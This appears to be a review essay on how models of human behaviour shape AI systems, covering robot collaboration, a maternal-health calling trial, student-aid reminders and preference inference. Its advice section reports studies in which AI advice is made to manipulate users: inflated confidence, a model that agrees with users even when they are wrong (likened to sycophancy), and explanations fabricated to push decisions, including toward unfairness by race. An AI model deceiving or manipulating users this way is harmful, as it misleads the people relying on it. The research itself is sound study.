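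In the main task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. The noisily rational model therefore gives the unstable tower a probability of at least 50%, whatever the value of θ. The risk-aware model can give the stable tower the higher probability. If people valued points by their square root (α = 0.5) and judged probabilities correctly, a 20% chance of 105 points would be worth about 2.0 to them and a certain 20 points about 4.5.

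Most of the 50 people who answered an online survey preferred the stable tower, and the risk-aware model matched their choices much better. It also did better in a survey of 30 people about driving through a yellow light. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and stopping was the worse option on average. When the chance was 95%, stopping was the better option and the two models were equally accurate. However, Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same choices they had used to fit them, which favours the model with more parameters.

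The laboratory experiment is a better test, though it had only ten participants, six of whom had worked with the robot before. After ten practice rounds, each participant built one tower with each version of the robot. Participants chose the stable tower 75% of the time. The noisily rational robot often reached for the cup that the person wanted and then had to replan. With the risk-aware robot, teams finished sooner (t = 2.89) and the robot's hand travelled a shorter distance (t = 2.24). The average reductions in time and distance were about 0.9 and 0.7 times the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two trials.

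Kwon and colleagues measure safety by the distance the hand travelled, but that distance reflects how often the robot got in the way, not how likely it was to hurt anyone. They report both results as significant at the 5% level, but with ten people a two-sided test requires t to exceed 2.26, and the safety result falls just short of significance.

Greater accuracy helped because it improved the prediction of which cup the person would take first, which the robot most needed to know. Counting the towers that earlier participants had built would have given the same prediction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that predicting this choice correctly helps, but weaker evidence for prospect theory.

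### A robot that guesses the next goal

Predictions can be wrong quite often and still help. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) had 196 people work with simulated robots on a screen. The person and the robot had to visit five or six locations as quickly as possible, and some locations needed both of them at once. A reactive robot replanned only when the person reached a location, whereas a predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way. For half of the participants, the predictive robot received the person's destination from the program. For the other half, it had to infer the destination from the person's movements.

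The robot that had to infer the goal got it wrong 27% of the time, but it still finished 0.47 seconds sooner than the reactive robot. The robot that knew the goal finished 0.69 seconds sooner than the reactive robot, so the inferring robot achieved about two-thirds of the time savings possible with perfect knowledge. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the inferring robot 0.91 points above the reactive robot, and the robot that knew the goal 1.44 points above it.

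The errors did little harm because the robot kept updating its guess and its plan. But the exact numbers depend on the study's design. Liu and colleagues made the person's figure walk in a curve so that the robot would sometimes guess wrong, and they chose layouts where they expected the predictive and reactive robots to perform differently.

### A robot among people at work

*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the studies with physical robots, tested whether average displacement error (ADE) is a good guide to how well a robot moves among people. The study had 80 participants at two sites, in Michigan and Toulouse. Two participants at a time built towers of blocks at tables around a 3.5-metre square while a robot drove between the tables. Each pair completed five rounds, and the robot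 used the same planner throughout. It ignored people in one round and used a different forecasting method in each of the other four. The table gives the ADE of those four methods.

| Forecasting method | ADE in Michigan (metres) | ADE in Toulouse (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| People stand still | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| People keep a constant velocity | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| HST (a neural network) | 1.20 | 1.09 |
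| CoHAN (assumes people cooperate with the robot) | 1.51 | 0.95 |

At both sites, people were more productive when forecast error was higher, completing about 0.004 to 0.005 more goals per second, or roughly one more per trial, for each extra 10 centimetres of error. This may be because people who walk faster get more done and are also harder to forecast, so the result doesn't show that bad forecasts helped them. Error was not significantly linked to discomfort or perceived workload, but people moved more smoothly when it was lower. Teams were more productive with the robot that ignored people than with HST or CoHAN, but people were less comfortable with it than with HST.

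Stratton and colleagues found that forecasts with the same ADE could differ greatly in how well they predicted a person's speed. A robot that underestimates someone's speed may try to cross in front of them and end up blocking their path. People also did much less than the robot to avoid collisions. In Michigan, they moved slightly towards a collision on average, which may be why CoHAN's forecasts were so poor there. The Michigan robot weighed 25 kilograms and the Toulouse robot 227, so people may have been more willing to give way to the larger machine. The sites also differed in other ways, and the study cannot separate the causes.

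All four methods were off by about a metre or more in a very small space. The robot was also limited to 0.3 metres per second, so it could move at most 1.44 metres during a 4.8-second forecast and had little scope to benefit from an accurate one. The study shows that ADE is a poor guide for choosing among forecasts this inaccurate, but a method with an error of 10 centimetres might still have helped.

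### Where to spend accuracy

Markkula and Dogar argue that developers should focus their modelling on the aspects of behaviour that most affect whether an interaction succeeds. They describe a feasible range of behaviours, which would let a person complete the task, and within it a smaller range that the person would prefer. A robot with a poor model can push people out of the preferred range, which makes the interaction slower or less pleasant. If it pushes them out of the feasible range, the task fails and someone may get hurt. In the cup task, the important aspect was the person's first choice of cup. For the robot among the tables, it may have been people's walking speed and willingness to give way.

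These aspects are easier to name after an experiment than before one. Markkula and Dogar suggest starting from how people interact with each other and asking how far a researcher could simplify a behaviour before the interaction turns out differently. Researchers can then test their guesses by removing parts of a model. For example, simulated drivers that merge and change lanes probably need to have consistent goals and respond to other drivers' signals, while a model for following the car ahead may not need to do either. Developers can't learn which aspects matter from a machine-learned model itself, so without this work they can't tell whether the model is good enough.

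The accuracy a robot needs can also change from one second to the next. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated car three models of another driver. The cheapest assumes a constant velocity. A second model assumes that the driver plans sensibly but expects the car to keep its velocity, and planning with it takes about twice as long. The most expensive one assumes that the driver responds to whatever the car does, and takes about four times as long. The car switches to a more expensive model when:

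Estimated gain in reward > λ × extra computing time

The designer chooses λ, which sets how heavily computing time is penalized. Planning with the more computationally demanding model just to measure the gain would use the computing time the program is meant to save. The program instead estimates how a small change to the current plan would affect the reward, and uses the driver's last observed action in place of the best model's forecast.

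Sripathy and colleagues tested the method from 30 starting positions in each of three scenarios. When the car had to pass a bottleneck or merge into a small gap, switching models earned almost as much reward as always using the best model, with much less computing. During the merge, the car used the most expensive model only until it was in the lane. Switching did less well when the car had to make room for another driver, because the reward came later and the rule looks only one step ahead. The other drivers were simulated. λ ranged from 0.01 to 5 across the scenarios, so a designer would have to tune it for each use.

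### Advice with inflated confidence

When an AI only gives advice, a useful model of people predicts what they will do with that advice. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) built such a model from 246 people's answers to yes-or-no questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. Participants answered each question, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answer. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants and was right about 80% of the time.

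People changed their answers after about half of the questions. One small neural network learned to predict whether a person would change an answer, and another learned to predict by how much. Vodrahalli and colleagues then used both networks to find the confidence display that would lead to the best final answers:

Displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αa + β)))

Here, a is the log-odds of the original confidence. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged, while setting both to 1 raises 60% to 80% and 90% to 96%. The recommended answer stays the same.

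They then tested the best-scoring formula, which overstated confidence, on about 50 new participants per task. Half saw the original confidence and half saw the inflated version. British participants did two of the tasks, and the inflated version raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across British and American participants combined was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

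Inflated confidence helps if it makes people follow advice that is better than their own judgement. Participants were right about 69% of the time before they saw any advice. In simulations, displaying inflated confidence added 3.1 points to final accuracy when the advice was right 85% of the time, 1.9 points at 79% and 0.7 points at 75%. If this trend continued, the gain would disappear at about 72%, and inflating confidence in less accurate advice would reduce final accuracy.

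People are not very good at recognising bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed an AI's advice 72% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. More detailed displays made them follow it more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports similar rates of 77% and 61% for difficult questions where participants saw a model's two best answers.

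Overstated confidence can also make useful advice less helpful. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked three groups of 42 people to identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 points when the displayed confidence averaged 70%, but by only 7.2 points when it averaged 80% and 6.5 points when it averaged 60%. The group with the overconfident AI took its advice more often but also accepted more of its mistakes. Vodrahalli and colleagues used more accurate advice and fitted the displayed confidence to people's behaviour, and either difference could explain why they found that overstating confidence helped.

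Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on their answers. The share who noticed rose to 74%, but participants trusted the AI's answers less and ignored more of its good advice, so they did no better overall. A gain from inflated confidence might therefore disappear once users found out about the inflation. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead people and say the method is not ready for practical use.

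### Training an adviser for the team

Behaviour-aware training changes what the AI is good at and leaves its stated confidence alone. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, assume that people take advice only when their confidence in their own answer falls below some threshold. The team's expected loss on each case is then:

Team loss = F(C) × person's loss + (1 − F(C)) × AI's loss

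Here C is the person's confidence and F(C) is the probability that the threshold is below C. Training can reduce only the AI's loss, so the best approach weights each training example by 1 − F(C). If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight is 1 − C. This weighting emphasizes the cases where people are likely to follow the AI's advice.

Mahmood and colleagues tested this with 130 people, who each classified 18 photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. The researchers estimated confidence from how often earlier participants had agreed about an image.

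| Percentage correct | Objects | Dog breeds | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone (a separate group) | 86 | 46 | 66 |
| Standard AI alone | 86 | 61 | 73 |
| Behaviour-aware AI alone | 63 | 71 | 67 |
| People with the standard AI | 82 | 55 | 68 |
| People with the behaviour-aware AI | 86 | 64 | 75 |

Teams of people and AI were more accurate when they used the less accurate AI. It was much worse at recognising objects, but people recognised those themselves and ignored its mistakes. This is the clearest case among these experiments of lower accuracy leading to better decisions by real people, and the crude rule about confidence was enough to produce it.

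The size of the benefit depends on the study's design. Mahmood and colleagues stopped training both AIs early because fully trained ones would have been so accurate that people would have had little to add. If the AI were much more accurate, it might be best to let it decide alone.

Bad advice about easy cases could also make people stop listening. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people follow advice on hard cases as often as the AI agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. Under that assumption, people who were always right about the objects in the photographs would follow the standard AI on 86% of dog breeds and the behaviour-aware AI on only 63%. The behaviour-aware AI's advantage on dogs would shrink to about 3 points, far below the 9 points that Mahmood and colleagues measured. Their participants evidently didn't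 lose trust this quickly, but they saw only 18 images.

As a remedy, Amin and colleagues combine two models. One gives accurate advice where people are unsure, and the other learns to agree with them where they are confident, even when they are wrong. The second model comes close to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The combination raised team accuracy by up to 6% over behaviour-aware AI on a benchmark built from the same kind of photographs and real data on people's accuracy and confidence, but no live users worked with it.

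### The same model with a different goal

A model of how people use advice can help someone steer their decisions towards any goal. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained neural networks to predict people's decisions from an AI's recommendation and its explanation. The explanations showed how much each feature of a case had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. Li and Yin then searched for the explanation most likely to produce a chosen decision, requiring only that it support the recommendation. The search didn't use the AI, so the resulting explanation didn't show how the AI worked.

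They tested these explanations on four tasks, with 46 to 92 people per condition. When the target was the best available combination of human and AI judgement, the altered explanations made people's decisions significantly more accurate in three tasks. When the target was to treat groups differently, for example by predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, decisions became significantly less fair in three tasks. In both cases, people rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than ordinary ones. The networks predicted only 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, so influencing people doesn't require a very accurate model of their behavior.

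Judging a model of human behaviour by people's final decisions cannot show whether the system informed or manipulated them. Someone also has to decide which final decisions count as good. It would be sensible to also require that the benefit remain after users are told what the system does. Behaviour-aware training might meet this requirement, since users could learn that the AI is good with dogs and bad with objects, but an explanation unrelated to the AI's reasoning probably would not.

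### Few people and little time

If ten people each try both versions of a robot, the average difference between versions must be about one standard deviation for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller effects usually reach significance in such a study only when chance has exaggerated them, so the gains Kwon and colleagues report may be larger than the true gains. With 80 people, the detectable difference falls to about a third of a standard deviation, or somewhat more if participants work in pairs and influence each other.

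A study with a few participants can expose a badly wrong assumption, such as the idea that people will share the work of avoiding a robot equally, but it can't establish safety. Stratton and colleagues' 40 pairs completed 200 trials, and even 200 trials without an injury would be consistent with a true injury rate of 1.5% per trial.

Even with more participants, these studies would not show how people adapt to an adviser over time. Stratton and colleagues' sessions lasted at most 50 minutes, and Liu and colleagues' participants took about 15 minutes on average. Vodrahalli and colleagues never told participants whether their answers were right, so they could not learn that the displayed confidence was too high. Someone who uses an adviser every day would see many of its confident mistakes, and might learn to discount its confidence or stop using it.

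## Randomised field trials

A field trial tests a model of human behaviour on people in their everyday lives, often over weeks or months. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so later differences between the groups must come from the treatment or from chance. The most relevant trial compared decision-focused with two-stage learning in a health programme for mothers in India. Other experiments, on student aid and customer retention, show what happens when an organisation accurately predicts a behaviour other than the one that matters for its decision.

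### Whom to phone in a maternal health programme

ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends weekly automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many stop listening, and 22% drop out within three months of enrolling. Health workers phone some of the women to encourage them and sort out problems, but there are far too few workers to phone everyone.

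Researchers working with ARMMAN treat this as a restless multi-armed bandit, a model in which a planner can act on only a few people at a time while everyone's situation keeps changing. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Her chance of being engaged next week depends on whether she is engaged now and whether a health worker phones her. The human model therefore uses facts such as each woman's age, income, education and stage of pregnancy to predict four probabilities for her, one for each combination of state and action.

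Finding the best schedule for thousands of women would take too much computation, so the programme ranks them by a score called the Whittle index. Suppose the planner received a bonus, measured in weeks of engagement, for every week in which nobody phoned a particular woman. Her Whittle index is the smallest bonus that would make not phoning her as good as phoning her. Each week, health workers phone the women with the highest indices.

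The index has a simple form for a woman who has stopped listening, if calls make no difference to women who are already engaged:

Index = γ(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − γ(q − p₀))

p₀ is her chance of being engaged next week without a call, p₁ is her chance with one, q is her chance of staying engaged once she is, and γ discounts later weeks. The table applies the formula to three invented women, with γ = 0.9.

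| | Woman A | Woman B | Woman C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of engaging next week without a call | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Chance of engaging next week with a call | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Chance of staying engaged | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Whittle index | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Woman C is the least likely to listen if left alone, but a call would barely change that. A call would have the largest immediate effect on woman B, but she would probably soon stop listening again. Woman A has the highest index because a call would have a fairly large and lasting effect on her.

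### Two models that differ only in training

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) developed the decision-focused version in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. Both versions use the same neural network and the same information about each woman, and both rank women by the Whittle index. The two-stage version learns the probabilities that best fit women's recorded engagement. During training, the decision-focused version turns its predictions into indices, works out whom the programme would have phoned, and uses past records to estimate how much engagement those calls would have produced. Wang and colleagues smooth the cut-off between women who get a call and women who don't, so that this estimate has a slope that training can use.

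Both models predict the effect of a call, but training the two-stage model to fit the records does little to make that prediction accurate. In the data Wang and colleagues used, about 20% of women received a call at some point in seven weeks, so only about 3% of the weekly observations show what happened after one. A model can fit the other 97% closely and still predict poorly who would respond to a call.

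Wang and colleagues compared the models on past records, using groups of 639 women with 18 calls a week. The two-stage model had the lower prediction error, but they estimated that the 126 calls it scheduled would have led women to listen to about 15 more messages in total than no calls, no better than phoning women at random. The decision-focused model's calls would have led to about 50 more messages than no calls. The women it selected were on average 17 weeks pregnant at enrolment, compared with 24 weeks for the two-stage model, and fewer of them had already given birth. The two groups did not differ significantly in income.

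In simulations, the decision-focused model's advantage shrank as the amount of data grew. This fits the theory that two-stage learning catches up once a model can get close to the truth.

### The trial with 9,000 women

Verma, Mate and colleagues (2022), in *Case Study*, then tested both models in what they describe as the first real-world study of decision-focused learning. They divided 9,000 women into three groups of 3,000 with similar backgrounds and initial engagement. In two groups, health workers phoned 300 women a week for six weeks, choosing them with the two-stage model in one group and the decision-focused model in the other. The third group received no calls. All three groups kept receiving the automated messages, and the researchers followed them until four weeks after the calls ended.

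The main outcome was the cumulative drop in engagement, which adds up, week by week, how far engagement had fallen from its starting level.

| | No calls | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement drops prevented, out of 1,765 | | 181 | 560 |
| Reduction compared with no calls | | 10% | 31% |
| p-value compared with no calls | | 0.48 | 0.024 |

The decision-focused group gained about one week of engagement for every three calls, while the two-stage group gained about one week for every ten. Only the decision-focused group did significantly better than the group that received no calls.

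The trial favours decision-focused learning over two-stage learning but leaves a reasonable chance that the two models were equally good. A significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. Verma and colleagues report no direct test between the two models on the main outcome, but their figures allow a rough one. The decision-focused model prevented 379 more drops than the two-stage model. If engagement varied equally within all three groups, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 100 fewer to 900 more, and the p-value is about 0.14.

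Direct tests compared the two models on how women's listening changed between the two weeks before a call and the two weeks after it. Women phoned under the decision-focused model listened to an average of 17 more seconds of each message, compared with about 7 under the two-stage model, a significant difference. But the two models selected different women. If the decision-focused model picked more women whose listening was about to recover anyway, it would have looked better on this measure without its calls being any more effective.

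An earlier trial gives another reason for caution. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) summarises five years of work with ARMMAN, including a seven-week trial of a similar two-stage model with 23,003 women. That model reduced engagement drops by 32% compared with no calls (p = 0.044), while phoning women in a fixed order reduced them by only 5%. The two-stage approach therefore did about as well in this trial as the decision-focused approach did in the later one. The women and the number of calls differed, but results for the same approach evidently vary a lot between trials.

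### Less accurate overall, more accurate where it mattered

After the trial, Verma and colleagues estimated each woman's true probabilities from her behaviour and used those estimates to score both models. They also worked out which women should have been at the top of the list each week.

| | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, all women | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Mean absolute error, women who should have been phoned | 0.37 | 0.35 |
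| Log loss, all women | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Log loss, women who should have been phoned | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Share of the right women on the list | 22% | 41% |

The decision-focused model was clearly less accurate overall. If the log loss is an average per week, it did worse than forecasting 50% for everyone. But it was slightly more accurate for the women who most needed a call, and its list contained nearly twice as many of them. Perrault and colleagues found the same pattern in security games, where training on the defender's results moved the errors to targets that mattered less.

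The "true" probabilities are rough estimates, since the trial lasted only ten weeks and no woman received more than one call. One week's response is weak evidence of how a particular woman responds to calls in general. The overall difference in accuracy is probably real, but the small differences among the women who should have been phoned are less certain.

### Testing the trial's statistics

The original significance tests also assumed that people's outcomes are independent, but whether a woman gets one of 300 calls depends on who else is in her group. *Evaluating Index-based Treatment Allocation in Underresourced Communities* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2025) develops methods that account for this dependence and applies them to the trial.

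The main method compares only the women who received calls with the women in the no-call group whom the same model would have selected. Leaving out everyone else removes much of the random variation. In simulations where a fifth of people received an intervention, this narrowed the confidence intervals to about a third of their width. The older approach also gave roughly valid intervals, so the original tests were probably imprecise rather than badly wrong.

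The benefit was smaller in the trial itself because health workers phoned 60% of each treated group. Over the original ten weeks, Boehmer and colleagues could not establish an average benefit from the two-stage model's calls. For the decision-focused model, the lower end of the confidence interval was around zero, so its benefit is less certain than the original p-value of 0.024 suggests.

The evidence was stronger for women phoned early, who had the highest indices. The decision-focused model's calls had a significant effect on women phoned in the first week, and on those phoned in the first two, three, four or five weeks. After adjusting for background differences between the groups, Boehmer and colleagues also found a significant effect for the two-stage model's early calls. Following the women for 25 weeks instead of ten strengthened the evidence of a benefit, so the effect of a call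 seems to last. The reanalysis is good evidence that well-chosen calls work, but it adds little evidence that one training method is better than the other.

### From listening to health

Both models were used to increase engagement, but ARMMAN's messages are supposed to improve health, so even a perfect schedule would have been of little use if listening changed nothing else. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect on health in a randomised study of 34,453 women in three cohorts, comparing calls scheduled by the decision-focused model with no calls. The study had no two-stage group, so it cannot show whether the training method affected health.

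Women who received calls listened more afterwards, while listening fell among comparable women who did not. Interviewers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to then asked 23 questions about health and the programme. In the first two cohorts, 30.6% of the women who had received calls were still taking calcium after giving birth, compared with 24.4% of those who had not (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). Dasgupta and colleagues describe both differences as significant, although the difference for iron is not significant at the usual 5% level.

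Their strongest result is for a question about the baby's birth weight, which 83.6% of women in the call group and 76.6% in the other group answered "correctly" (p = 0.008). They interpret this as better knowledge, but the scoring counted any weight of 2.5 kilograms or more as correct, so a mother who accurately reported a lower weight would have been marked wrong. About 99% of women in both groups said they knew the weight. The result may therefore reflect heavier babies, and a real effect on birth weight would matter more than better knowledge.

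The result could also be due to chance, because with more than 20 questions, about one would be expected to reach the 5% threshold even if the calls had no effect. Most of the others showed no clear difference. The third cohort showed no significant improvement, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to its higher level of listening from the start. The comparison was slightly uneven because the call group included only women who had answered the health worker's call, about 77% of those selected, whereas nobody had screened the other group this way. Women who answer calls may also be more likely to take their supplements.

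### Reminding the wrong students

Both ARMMAN models predicted how people would respond to a call, and differed only in the loss used to train them. Many organisations make the more basic mistake of predicting who is most likely to miss a deadline, cancel a contract or fall ill, and then helping those people first. This approach, called risk targeting, ignores the treatment effect, which is how much the intervention would change what a given person does. A risk model can be perfectly accurate and still rank people in the wrong order for help, as the example of woman C shows.

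In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) compared the two kinds of targeting with data from over 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. Students had to renew their applications for federal financial aid each year, preferably by a June deadline. In two randomised experiments, some students received extra reminders by email and text message. The reminders raised the share who renewed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

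Athey and colleagues then asked which students a college should remind if it could remind only some of them. They compared targeting rules without running a separate campaign for each, by reanalysing the 2017 experiment, in which a randomly chosen half of the students had received reminders. Among the students a rule would have reminded, they used the results of those who had received reminders, and among the rest, they used the results of those who had not. They tested each rule on students whose data had not been used to build it. Because reminders were assigned at random, the comparison avoids the bias that can affect estimates from ordinary records.

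Reminding the students least likely to renew worked very poorly, while reminding those most likely to worked fairly well. These results are linked because if the half most likely to renew accounts for more than half of the total benefit, the other half must account for less. Starting with the students who seemed most in need was therefore worse than choosing at random.

The best rule started with students who had an intermediate chance of renewing and left those with a low chance until last. Reminding half of the students in this order achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. Among 10,000 students like those in 2017, reminding everyone would lead to about 640 extra renewals by the deadline. Reminding a random half would lead to 320, and reminding the half chosen by this rule would lead to about 480.

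A simple model can explain this pattern. Suppose a reminder multiplies every student's odds of renewing by 1.3, which would raise the 2017 average from 37% to about 43%. A student with a 10% chance of renewing would gain 2.6 percentage points, one with a 50% chance would gain 6.5, and one with a 90% chance would gain 2.1. Undecided students are easier to sway than those who have almost made up their minds. Since the average chance was 37%, the students most likely to renew were probably closer to 50% than those least likely to, which would explain why reminding them worked better.

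Students who had left college before the reminders went out also gained less from them. They could still apply for aid for the following year, but they were less likely to return. A risk model would correctly flag many of these students as unlikely to renew, so targeting by risk would send reminders to students who benefited little from them.

### Customers about to leave

Companies face the same choice when they try to keep customers. Ascarza (2018) found that targeting a retention programme at the customers most likely to leave worked considerably worse than targeting by estimated treatment effects. Athey and colleagues describe the study as an early comparison of the two approaches and say that later marketing studies have had similar results.

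Suppose an offer reduces one customer's chance of leaving from 80% to 78% and another's from 30% to 20%. A company that targets the customers most likely to leave would send the offer to the first, although it would lower the second customer's chance of leaving by five times as many percentage points. Even a perfect model of who will leave would not correct this choice, and neither would more data of the same kind. Training the model on the company's decisions would help only if the data showed how customers respond to offers.

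### The case for predicting risk anyway

The best argument for risk targeting is that an organisation can use its existing records to predict what people will do if left alone, whereas estimating treatment effects usually takes an experiment. Treatment effects are also harder to estimate precisely.

The effect of a reminder is harder to estimate than a renewal rate. With 1,000 similar students who received no reminder, a college could estimate their renewal rate with a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points. If it reminded half of them, the standard error of the estimated effect would be roughly 3 points. Effects can also vary less than renewal rates. Renewal rates can differ greatly between groups of students, but the reminders' effect differed by only about three to five points between students with above-average and below-average predicted effects.

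This noise mattered in the student experiment. Athey and colleagues estimated each student's treatment effect with a causal forest, a flexible method that looks for groups in which an intervention has different effects. Reminding the half of students with the highest estimates achieved 68% of the full benefit, compared with 75% for the best rule. The forest's estimates were also not well calibrated and tended to exaggerate the differences between students. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022) similarly found that when estimates of treatment effects are noisy, ranking people by what they would do without the intervention can work better than ranking them by those estimates.

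The argument about noise is correct, but it does not justify helping the people at highest risk first. A precise risk score is useful only if the organisation knows how risk relates to the treatment effect, and that relationship differs from case to case. If the college had assumed that students at the highest risk would gain most, its accurate predictions would have made the targeting worse than random, whereas assuming that students at the lowest risk would gain most would have worked fairly well. Without an experiment, the college would have had no reliable way to tell which assumption was right.

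Athey and colleagues used both kinds of information. They predicted each student's chance of renewing without a reminder, which they could do fairly precisely, and used the experiment to learn how the effect of a reminder depended on that chance. They therefore had to estimate only a few numbers from the noisy comparison, not a separate effect for every kind of student. This approach would work less well if students with the same chance of renewing responded very differently to a reminder. The ARMMAN programme has a similar problem. Shah, Suggala and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Public Health Intervention Planning Using Decomposition-Based Decision-Focused Learning* that such programmes rarely have enough data on interventions to support complicated models of each person.

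An organisation may also legitimately want to help the people in greatest need, even if others would gain more. A risk score serves that goal only if the help works for people at high risk. The students least likely to renew gained little from the reminders, so giving them priority would have done little to meet their need. Athey and colleagues suggest developing different messages for students who respond weakly, and a risk score could help identify the students who need them.

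## Models of human preference: right predictions and wrong goals

The colleges that sent reminders knew their goal, and their records showed which students met it. Many AI systems have to learn the goal from people's choices. Developers can check a predicted choice against the real one, but nobody records the goal behind it. A model can therefore predict people's choices perfectly and still lead a system to pursue something those people don't want.

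*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes two uses of a human model. A forward model predicts what people will do, given their goals and beliefs. An inverse model infers people's goals and beliefs from their actions. The main technique for this is inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes a person's choices and assumes a behavioural model, which is a rule for how goals lead to choices. It then finds the reward function that best explains the choices, where a reward function scores each outcome by how much the person wants it. A system then acts to earn a high score on that function.

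Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two obstacles to inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour. Several reward functions may explain the same behaviour, and the behavioural model is always somewhat wrong. Both problems matter for a system that has to help the person, though not much for one that only has to imitate them.

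### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Suppose someone eats cake on 90% of the evenings when there is some in the house. They may eat it because they want it, or because they can't resist it despite wanting not to. Both accounts in the table use a noisily rational model, in which the chance of eating is 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and u is the value of eating plus the pull of temptation.

| | Wants the cake | Wants not to eat it |
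|---|---|---|
| Value of eating the cake | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| Pull of temptation | 0 | 3.2 |
| Predicted chance of eating it | 90% | 90% |
| Average value of having cake in the house, per evening | 2.0 | −0.9 |

Both accounts make the same predictions, so accuracy scores cannot distinguish between them. But an assistant that does the shopping should buy cake only if the first account is correct.

If we watched the person shop and they never bought cake, the second account would look more likely. But this conclusion assumes that choices made in advance reflect people's goals better than choices made at the table, and we can't confirm that from the records.

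Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't infer a person's goals without further assumptions, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward function and a "planner", which is the person's way of turning goals into actions, including every bias. A pair fits if the planner, given the reward function, produces the observed behaviour. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is. So an assistant without such assumptions can't rule out any goal. Whatever it does, its regret under some possible goal is at least half of the largest regret possible.

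Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest.

| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters | Nothing | Ignores goals and acts as observed |
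| No mistakes | To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| Only mistakes | To avoid exactly what they do | Always picks the worst action |

Each of these explanations takes little more code than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation probably takes more, because it must also specify the person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Reversing both the goal and the planner in any sensible explanation also produces one of almost the same length that predicts the same behaviour but has the opposite goal. These comparisons depend on the programming language, but they hold in any language that can express such operations briefly.

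Assuming that people get what they want more often than the reverse makes it fairly easy to rule out the opposite goal. The explanation that people make no mistakes is a greater practical danger because it resembles economists' assumption that choices reveal preferences, and an assistant that accepted it would buy the cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Developers have to build some of these assumptions into their systems, and they can't use predictive accuracy to choose which.

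### When a wrong assumption barely affects predictions

A program with limited data may reject the right explanation of a person's behavior because a wrong one predicts slightly better. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would make the model less accurate than the first.

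In their second example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. They simulated a program that assumes she plans well apart from random mistakes. After she has waited six days, the program assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally writes it, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the program now attributes the whole record to random mistakes. A second program allows that she may give too much weight to immediate effort, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring. An assistant using the first program might have stopped reminding her just when she needed reminders.

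A program can also misjudge people's goals if it is wrong about what they know. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes they knew this may conclude that they wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the person's goals and focusing on getting those right, a similar idea to decision-focused learning.

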